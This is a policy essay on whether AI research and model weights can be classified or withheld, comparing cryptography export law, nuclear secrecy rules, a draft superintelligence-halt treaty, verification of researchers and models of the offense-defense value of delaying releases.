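The government reviews that began in 2026 apply to finished AI models. Some researchers also want to restrict the research behind those models, including work by people without a government contract or security clearance. The closest precedent is cryptography, the science of codes, because American officials spent more than twenty years trying to control mathematical ideas that anyone could write as a computer program.

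### Cryptography and voluntary review

American law had treated encryption as a munition since 1954, so exporting it without the government's permission was a crime. The law affected few civilians at first, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition at home. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate in secret without first agreeing on a key. The NSA had regarded the technique as classified, though it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets.

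The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers scheduled a symposium for 1977 that was to include examples of powerful new encryption schemes (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially told the institute that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers presented their work anyway.

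Officials could also order inventors not to disclose the contents of their patent applications, and they issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades. In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined invention secrecy, cryptography and nuclear restricted data in a single report, three areas in which the state was restricting knowledge that private citizens had produced.

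The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of mostly academics, formed at the agency's request, recommended that cryptographers send it their manuscripts before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. The plan resembled Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, but the physicists had been willing to cooperate because there was a war. It also had no effect on people who didn't submit their work, such as Phil Zimmermann, who released a free encryption program called PGP on the internet in 1991.

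### The Bernstein case

The export rules, unlike the review, were compulsory. As a student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with the human-readable source code. The State Department told him the code was a munition and he would need an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. That December, President Clinton moved control over most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but in August 1997 the judge found the new rules unconstitutional too. She suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

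A three-judge appeals panel upheld her decision in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules burdened scientific expression and gave officials "boundless discretion". She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Under her conditions for any licensing of speech, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, officials could delay publication only for a brief, specified time and would have to prove in a speedy court review that suppression was necessary. The majority was not very secure, since one of its two judges found merit in the dissent, as Internet Library notes.

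That September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing by the full court and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place, because in January 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on retail and open-source encryption. A withdrawn opinion has no authority as precedent, so this one is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest when they describe it as persuasive but not binding.

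In April 2000 a federal appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Courts have since upheld restrictions on programs that defeat copy protection and on computer files for making untraceable guns. A government would therefore struggle to argue that research loses its protection merely because it is written as code, but it might still win by showing that the code does something dangerous. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

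The defeat of the encryption rules also does not prove that all secrecy about code must fail. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales because they had to ship products with weaker encryption abroad. Encryption protects the people who use it, so the government was asking the public to accept a weaker defence to make spying easier. It would have had a stronger case for restricting code used mainly for attack.

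### Prior restraint and AI research

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic one forbids someone to publish particular material, while an administrative one makes people get permission first. They expect that enforcing the classification of private AI research would be a classic restraint, and that requiring a licence to release a model would be an administrative one.

The usual test for a classic prior restraint comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Although the history was classified, the government still needed a court order to stop a newspaper from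 publishing it.

The judge in the *Progressive* case blocked an article on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon whose destructive power was well known. The government would have a harder time blocking a paper on a more efficient way to train AI models, because the paper harms nobody until someone uses the method, along with a lot of computing power, to build a model that does damage. Mark and Scher conceded in 2025 that AI's destructive power, unlike the bomb's, had not yet been demonstrated. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government an incident to cite, but a court would still want to know how publishing a particular method would lead directly to something much worse.

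Controls on a finished model would be easier to defend in court. People write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with colleagues, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as speech. Model weights are billions of numbers that mainly instruct a machine, and nobody lists them to express an idea, so Mark and Scher expect weights to get less protection or none. If they are right, the government has more freedom to restrict a model than to restrict the ideas that would let someone else build it.

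A licensing system might survive even if weights counted as speech, provided that officials used clear standards, decided quickly, had to justify each refusal and could be challenged in court. Mark and Scher also rely on a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful ways of resolving conflicts to organisations the government had listed as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts might accept restrictions based on a future danger, particularly AI-assisted biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of the listed organisations, and a scientist who publishes a paper is not working with one.

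Congress would have to act first. The Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has such authority over AI research. They also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the normal rule-making process, which can involve two reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period between them. AI methods could change before a rule took effect. But without a comment period, researchers would lose their best chance to point out that a definition is too broad, and a court might later strike it down.

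### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act's born-secret rule could apply to a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon, even if the model worked out the answer from public sources.

With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and can filter the answers, so perhaps only a forbidden answer would be restricted data. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and extract the same information, so the weights themselves might be restricted data as soon as training put the information there. The government could subpoena a developer to examine a model's answers, and ask a court to block a release.

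Criminal penalties require an intent to harm the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to harm it. Zhang and Henderson think the second condition could be easy to meet. The judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed it was met once he found the information dangerous, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make nuclear weapons. A company that is open about this risk could therefore be supplying evidence against itself, which is a worrying incentive to stay quiet. However, the argument depends heavily on a single trial judge's temporary order.

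The Act might also override state laws on the same danger. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the nuclear part may already fall under exclusive federal control. They want the government to publish thresholds and to give small developers a clear way to have their models checked, since informal conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. A developer without staff who hold security clearances also can't easily tell whether a model's answer about bombs is right, because the information needed to check it is secret.

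They end by questioning whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps in building a weapon, such as getting uranium or plutonium, which a model can't supply.

### Classification on the nuclear model

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI research in general, but Mark and Scher describe how Congress could write a similar law for AI. It would let certain agencies classify kinds of research behind the most advanced models, such as better training methods, and decide when to release it. The law would apply to universities and companies as well as government, and anyone who published the classified research would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information.

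Private sharing is harder to notice than publication. Mark and Scher give the example of Jack Teixeira, who posted secret American documents about the war in Ukraine on the chat service Discord. Unlike most AI researchers, he held a security clearance and had accepted the secrecy rules. Prosecuting a leak can also force the government to reveal more of the secret in court, so agencies often deal with leaks quietly.

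Safety researchers would depend on the same officials. Someone who discovered a dangerous flaw in a classified training method could not warn colleagues outside the system until the government released the finding. Independent researchers might also be unable to learn how the models they were testing had been trained. Officials could make exceptions for safety research, but they would first have to understand the work well enough to recognize it.

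### The draft agreement of 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop much of the AI research that classification would let cleared people continue in secret. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning to control it. Under their draft treaty, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

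The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek R1 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. But these limits would not work for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the two limits, in a little over four years. A developer could then match a model at today's upper limit with a run too small to need approval. A single invention can also bring more than a year's progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

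Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods of training across scattered computers, or of getting around the computing limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A new international office, with a representative from each member state, would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything prohibited. This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, with the outside checks he wanted, except that accidental discoveries would go into a secure reporting system.

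The agreement is meant to give safety researchers time. One suggested condition for lifting it is several years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet Article VIII has no separate category for safety research. It expressly allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery, and would presumably also allow a safety method that did not make AI more capable in general. But some safety methods do, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial boom.

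### Looking for forbidden research

Under Article IX of the draft, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* develops these ideas into 28 possible measures but does not choose which research to ban. It assumes that governments will want to detect three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known AI company that breaks the rules, and a small group of determined researchers.

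The paper rates whistleblowers and ordinary spying as the best ways to detect secret projects. It suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government may have to wait years for a whistleblower to come forward, as Western governments did for Pasechnik.

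Known companies could run software that checks their code and reports to inspectors only whether it contains forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors might also examine training runs on large, monitored computers for undeclared methods. A group that invented something in secret would then struggle to use it on a large scale without being noticed.

The invention of new methods might be almost impossible to detect. The paper cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight top-grade chips for about half of the methods introduced in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement requires monitoring only for groups of more than 16 such chips. A secret research group could get quite far, but it would still need more computing power to find out which of its ideas were worth using, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in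 large ones.

### Defining the work in advance

A ban on making AI "significantly" more capable is harder to apply than a ban on making a bomb, because someone has to predict what research will lead to. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper and tested it mainly on translation. An official applying Article VIII at the time could easily have taken the paper for permitted work on a specific application. Officials could have changed the definition later, but many researchers would already have read the paper.

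They could avoid this mistake by banning anything that might turn out to be general, but that would stop much useful research. American biologists face the same choice under the funding policy of July 2026, but a wrong guess there affects only their grants and eligibility for federal money. Under the draft agreement, a researcher who guessed wrong could face criminal penalties. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that high-risk researchers register their plans in advance, so that they would at least know whether their work was allowed, though it admits that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

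In the United States, a vague definition would also be open to the objection Judge Fletcher raised to the encryption rules, that they gave officials too much discretion. An international agreement would not avoid this problem, because the Constitution still applies to laws that carry out a treaty.

### The cost of monitoring researchers

Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people can advance the most capable models. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and many millions know the basics of AI. An intelligence service could probably keep track of a few thousand people, but a ban meant to catch unexpected inventions would also have to cover people outside that group.

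People monitored to enforce restrictions on AI research would give up a good deal of privacy. The more intrusive measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* include monitoring software on work devices, lie-detector tests, and secure offices where phones are not allowed. The paper warns that governments could misuse some measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Good scientists might also leave the field, including those working on safety. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review reached a similar conclusion about secrecy, warning that discouraging research would eventually weaken American security.

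Scher and colleagues also consider paying people to comply. From 1994, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A similar programme might work for AI researchers, although matching leading AI companies' pay would be expensive.

If AI systems take over the research, monitoring them constantly would raise fewer objections than monitoring people, but someone could copy a system and run it unobserved. A secret project would then need only computing power and a capable model, not a team of experts who might reveal it.

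### States that do not join

An American law would not bind researchers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might reach the same point in perhaps two years. These are rough guesses. Classification, unlike a halt, would let American companies keep working in secret, but foreign laboratories could still publish their own discoveries.

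The draft agreement is meant to make staying out unattractive. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, but would generally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members. The coalition would also use diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a project that seemed likely to succeed. These measures would put the most pressure on countries that have to import their chips. They would have less effect on a country that already had enough hidden chips or was too powerful to coerce.

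Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such an agreement. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and openness. They also acknowledge that even with the agreement in force, leaders might have to weigh the danger that a secret project would succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

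## Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

Proposals to classify or ban AI research borrow heavily from nuclear law, which keeps certain categories of knowledge secret, controls materials and uses inspectors. That system suited nuclear weapons partly because of features that other technologies may not share. Pathogen research differs from nuclear physics in several of these respects, and AI differs from both.

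### Five properties compared

| Property | Nuclear weapons physics | Pathogen research | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium, for every bomb | Nothing comparable, since laboratories can order DNA | Advanced chips, mostly for training |
| Separation of civil from military use | Fairly clear for bomb designs, poor for reactors | Poor | Almost none |
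| Who holds the knowledge | Governments and their contractors | Universities, public institutes and companies in many countries | A few companies for the best models, with much of the underlying science public |
| Speed of independent rediscovery | Weeks for some basic physics, years for a working bomb | Months or years for a difficult experiment | Months for a model of similar ability |
| How much disclosure helps defenders | Very little | Somewhat, but slowly | A good deal for software flaws, much less for biological misuse |

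If a weapon needs a scarce material, a government can still control the weapon after some secrets leak. Making influenza requires no such material, which was one of Kurzweil and Joy's reasons for wanting to guard the 1918 genome.

Who bears the burden of secrecy depends largely on how easily civil and military uses can be separated. Few civilians needed bomb designs, though companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations did need some of the government's secrets. In biology, vaccine researchers and weapon makers use many of the same methods. The uses of AI are even harder to separate, because a bank and a hacker may want the same model for the same skill.

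Wartime governments employed most of the physicists who understood fission, so they could impose secrecy through jobs and contracts. Most virologists work in places where a career depends on publishing. AI companies already keep secrets from competitors, which makes their best methods easier to withhold than a virologist's results. But when their engineers change jobs, they still know what worked at their last company.

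Ideas have spread or reappeared quickly in all three fields. The Paris and Columbia groups found within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons, and two laboratories made airborne H5N1 at about the same time. But the Soviet Union didn't have a working bomb until four years after the United States. In AI, comparable working systems also tend to appear within months, which is probably the biggest difference from the nuclear case.

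### Computing power and fissile material

People who want to control AI often treat computing power like plutonium. The comparison is reasonable for training, because a leading model requires a huge number of advanced chips, only a few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Governments can block sales of the chips to rivals, as the United States has done with China, although in January 2026 it began considering some sales case by case.

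Groves overestimated American control of uranium, and control of chips may not last either, since China is trying to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. But making chips is harder than finding ore, so control of chips may last much longer.

The comparison fails once a model has been trained. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, eleven days after announcing it.

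People still need hardware to run a model after it is published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital can download the model but not run it. Smaller models need less hardware. The larger of the two that OpenAI published in 2025 runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. The hardware barrier to any particular ability therefore seems to last about a year. A limit on chips would still restrict how many copies someone could run at once, which matters for a large attack.

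Legal conditions do little to restore control over published weights. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that Chinese military users ignored it. They also cite research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it. Controlling computing power is therefore most useful before a model exists. Afterwards, protection depends mainly on the developer preventing theft of the weights and choosing not to publish them.

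### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a dangerous finding informs attackers and defenders at the same time. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain more if they would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and if they have the skill to use it. The same is true of defenders, but they must also be able to find a countermeasure that works and reaches the people at risk.

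Disclosing software flaws usually passes these tests. An attacker may already know about a flaw, while the company that wrote the program may not. Once the company knows, it can generally fix the code and send the fix to every user. The threat of publication also gives a slow company a reason to act. For these reasons, computer security specialists came to favour disclosing flaws after a delay for repairs.

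A weakness in the human body is harder to fix than a software flaw, because nobody can rewrite everyone's immune system. Even a quickly developed vaccine takes far longer than a software fix, and the virus may change in the meantime. Some pathogens still have no good vaccine after decades of work. Knowing a bomb's design helps defenders even less, since understanding the bomb doesn't make a city safer from it.

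Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security without checking that the comparison held. Some misuse of AI exploits flaws that engineers can patch, but some deceives people directly, for example by imitating a relative's voice on the phone, and a software update can't teach everyone to recognize the deception.

The difficulty is worse for a general-purpose model than for a single paper, because the same model might find software flaws and also advise on growing a virus. Publishing its weights could help defenders fix the flaws and help attackers grow the virus, and the developer can't release the weights for one use while withholding them for the other. Keeping the model behind an interface lets the developer set different rules for different uses, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra, though filters do not catch everything.

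Patching is also becoming less reliable as a defence. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the browser's developers usually keep detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study the fix for clues to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had developed working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

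People in the industry disagree about who benefits overall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Delangue is probably right about large technology companies that update their own systems. Papadatos's point applies better to hospitals, which may run old software long after a patch is released.

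### Whom withholding delays

Arguments for withholding an AI model usually assume that doing so delays attackers. Commey examined this assumption with a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up a decision's benefits and harms to society. In the welfare model, a laboratory has already built a dual-use AI model and has four options. It can keep the AI model behind a controlled interface, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with very few safeguards.

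Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, imitate the model through distillation or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many scattered organisations and software maintainers, who often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

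While the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long it has waited. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of finding one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would raise both groups' chances of access to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so the defenders would gain more if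 the model is equally useful to both. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

This does not mean the laboratory should publish. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the capability, so release would give them nearly all of it. The model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release still helps them slightly more than it helps defenders.

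Giving defenders early access works only if they finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly be better.

Z.ai gave defenders a two-week head start with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. At that speed, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of finishing within two weeks. Z.ai's partners may have been much faster, and two weeks may be enough to find the worst dangers, but it is very little time to repair other people's software.

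Early access for defenders followed by release after 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards under the baseline assumptions. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with few safeguards in 7 per cent. These figures depend on which combinations Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Wider ranges for the assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32 per cent, and narrower ones cut it to 8 per cent.

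The model therefore cannot determine what a laboratory should do. Nobody has measured most of its inputs, including how quickly adversaries find substitutes and how many attackers would depend on public release. It also treats the two groups' waits as independent, which is unrealistic when another company publishes a comparable AI model and both groups get it on the same day. And it takes the severity of a catastrophe as given, although people who disagree about releasing AI models often disagree mainly about that. It still shows that "withholding buys time" is incomplete until someone says who gets the time and what they will do with it.

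### How far open-weight models lag

The best available evidence on how long a company can keep a capability to itself is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly from about three months in October 2025, so open models are not steadily catching up on this measure.

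The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3.

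These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It concluded that the public tests might understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that standard evaluations use simple setups rather than the specialised coding tools that developers train their models to use. The American testing centre CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

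A lag is also only a rough measure of the delay that secrecy causes. An open-weight developer with fewer chips would probably trail OpenAI even if OpenAI published everything. Similarly, the shortage of plutonium probably caused more of the 49-month gap between the first American and Soviet bomb tests than secrecy did. On the other hand, companies use new models internally before selling them, so a gap between release dates can miss months in which only one company had the capability.

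### A rule for weighing delay

A simple rule shows why the length of the delay matters so much. Withholding is worthwhile if

L × (h − b) > C

L is the number of months secrecy delays other people, h is the harm avoided each month of the delay, and b is the benefit lost each month, including the benefit to defenders. C is the fixed cost of secrecy, such as building secure facilities and vetting staff. Harms and benefits have to be in the same units.

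Suppose h − b is 2 and C is 10. A delay of 4 months, like Epoch AI's general lag, gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is less than 10, so withholding fails the test. A delay of 49 months, like the gap between the two bomb tests, gives 2 × 49 = 98, so withholding passes. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured h, b or C for either technology, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same for both.

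The break-even point in this example is 5 months, so a cyber lag of 6 months would pass, while the general lag of 4 months fails. These estimates are so close that a small error in any of them could reverse the answer. The nuclear case is less sensitive to such errors. Even if secrecy caused only 12 of the 49 months, the result would be 24, which still passes.

If b is larger than h, each additional month of withholding makes things worse. This could happen when serious attackers already have a substitute and defenders do not, because withholding then prevents much less harm while defenders still lose the benefit.

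The rule also leaves unclear what counts as harm avoided. If a method for making a dangerous virus becomes public in four months instead of today, the danger is only postponed. The delay prevents lasting harm only if somebody uses the time, for example to develop a vaccine or repair software. A short delay with a good plan may therefore be worth more than a long one without a plan, and a single monthly figure for h can easily obscure this.

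### Hands-on skill

In biology, someone who obtains dangerous information may still be unable to use it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps for making a virus from genetic material.

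About 5 per cent of the group with language models completed the main sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included both a small disadvantage and more than a doubling.

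This result is much less alarming than the studies in which language models helped novices reach expert level on computer-based biology tasks. A language model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the novice still has to notice when the cells look wrong. The trial is consistent with the earlier example of the genome transplants, in which an expert did far better than the colleague working beside her.

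The result does not settle the question, partly because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on completion. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at helping someone find a mistake from a photograph or a description. The trial did not measure how much a model would help a trained virologist, who already has the hands-on skill and may lack only a particular idea.

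Computer attacks have no comparable barrier. An AI agent can write an attack, run it, see why it failed and try again without anyone doing laboratory work. Anyone who copies a model's weights also gets its skills, whereas downloading a biologist's paper does not transfer her years of practice. The evidence about novices in laboratories therefore offers little reassurance about publishing a model that is good at hacking.

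### Rediscovery by AI

If an AI system can work out a finding on its own, withholding the paper may achieve nothing. Software provides the clearest evidence that this can happen. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks during a collaboration with Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 is even more relevant, because the model used public fixes to work out the kind of detail that Mozilla normally keeps in private bug reports.

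Results in software are unusually easy to rediscover because a computer can check them, for example by running an attack on a test machine. Mathematics has the same advantage, as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest. Much AI research does too, although a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full scale takes a lot of computing power.

In the physical sciences, an AI system can propose answers much faster than anyone can test them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that as the cost of generating a hypothesis approaches zero, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck. Simulations can rule out some bad ideas, but they are often crude, and an AI system may find a solution that works only because of an error in the simulation. A model might produce a thousand plausible mutations for a virus, including the dangerous one, without identifying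 which one it is. A paper that identifies it would spare an attacker from having to test the others.

The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment relied on weapons scientists for the results of their imaginary experiments. An AI system working from the published literature also needs reliable experimental results. In 1940, such a system could have suggested carbon for a reactor, but it could not have replaced the measurement that German scientists got wrong.

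Rediscovery also requires someone to notice the right connection, which the Berkeley physicists who came close to plutonium in 1940 failed to do. The difficulty of noticing it protects a secret less when an AI system can search thousands of possible connections, and a hint that the secret exists makes the search easier. If a laboratory announces a dangerous result but withholds the method, the announcement may be the part most useful to a capable model.

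So withholding research can still be worthwhile, but AI changes which research is worth withholding. Experimental data that took years to collect may be worth keeping secret long after a model can guess the theory behind them, but an argument built entirely from public papers probably will not be. Before withholding such an argument, a researcher could give the same papers to a current open-weight model on a computer she controls and see whether it reaches her conclusion. If it does, withholding her paper is unlikely to protect anyone for long. If it does not, she would need to repeat the test when the next model comes out, because the result applies only to the model she tested.

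## Who should decide what is withheld?

A researcher who tests whether a public model can reproduce her finding still has to decide whether to publish it, and she may not be the best person to decide. Editors, funders, companies, expert boards and governments have all made such decisions, sometimes about the same paper.

### Seven possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it may gain or lose | To whom it answers | How others can challenge it |
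|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The work itself, in detail | Credit and career | Employer and funder | Hardly at all, if nobody else has seen the result |
| Journal | The finished paper and reviewers' opinions | Prestige and readers | Its publisher or scientific society | Authors can try another journal |
| Funder | The proposal, before work starts | The success of the field it supports | Government or donors | Applicants can appeal or find other money |
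| Company | Its own systems, better than any outsider | Sales, investment and trade secrets | Its owners and the law | Customers can leave, and regulators or courts may step in |
| Expert board | Several fields, plus whatever authors and officials provide | Members' grants and reputations | Whoever appoints it | Officials can reject its advice |
| National government | Intelligence about threats | Security and political advantage | Voters and the legislature | Courts, elections and information requests |
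| International body | Mostly what its members share | Its members' support | Member states | Members can refuse to join, or leave |

Researchers usually understand a result before anyone else, but they may miss its importance for weapons, as physicists at Berkeley did in 1940 when they observed the first step towards plutonium. They also tend to gain more from publishing than from keeping quiet. If a researcher withholds a result entirely, others can't contest the decision because they don't know about it.

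Editors are further from the work and can ask outside experts, but they see it late. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference before the government asked the journals to cut anything. An editor's refusal also achieves little if another journal accepts the paper.

A funder can act earliest, when a project is still a proposal and stopping it is least disruptive. But a funder that has supported a field for years has a stake in it, as the NIH did in the bird flu research. A funder also has no power over research that others fund, which is how the Boston University experiment of 2022 escaped federal review.

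An AI company employs and funds its researchers and often publishes their work itself, so outsiders might not be involved until the model is nearly on sale. The company can profit both from selling the model and from keeping its methods secret. Outsiders who want to object have little information to use, which was one of Schneier's complaints about Project Glasswing.

An expert board can combine knowledge of virology, security and law, but its answer depends heavily on who sits on it. The NSABB and the WHO's group of mostly influenza researchers disagreed about redacting the same bird flu papers. An advisory board also cannot make anyone follow its recommendations.

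A government may know about threats that it cannot describe to a scientist, and it can impose its decisions on people who disagree. A democratic government is easier to hold to account than a company, but often too slowly to help, as the disputes over *The Progressive*, Fouchier's paper and Anthropic's models showed. People also cannot easily challenge rules they are not allowed to read, such as the unpublished American framework for AI models.

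The people who know most about a piece of research generally have the most to gain from either publishing or withholding it, so it makes sense for someone else to decide after hearing from them. The American funding policy of July 2026 tries to do this by placing its review body outside the funding agency. Government reviewers now examine some finished AI models, but nobody outside the company has to examine the research that led to them.

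### The unilateralist's curse

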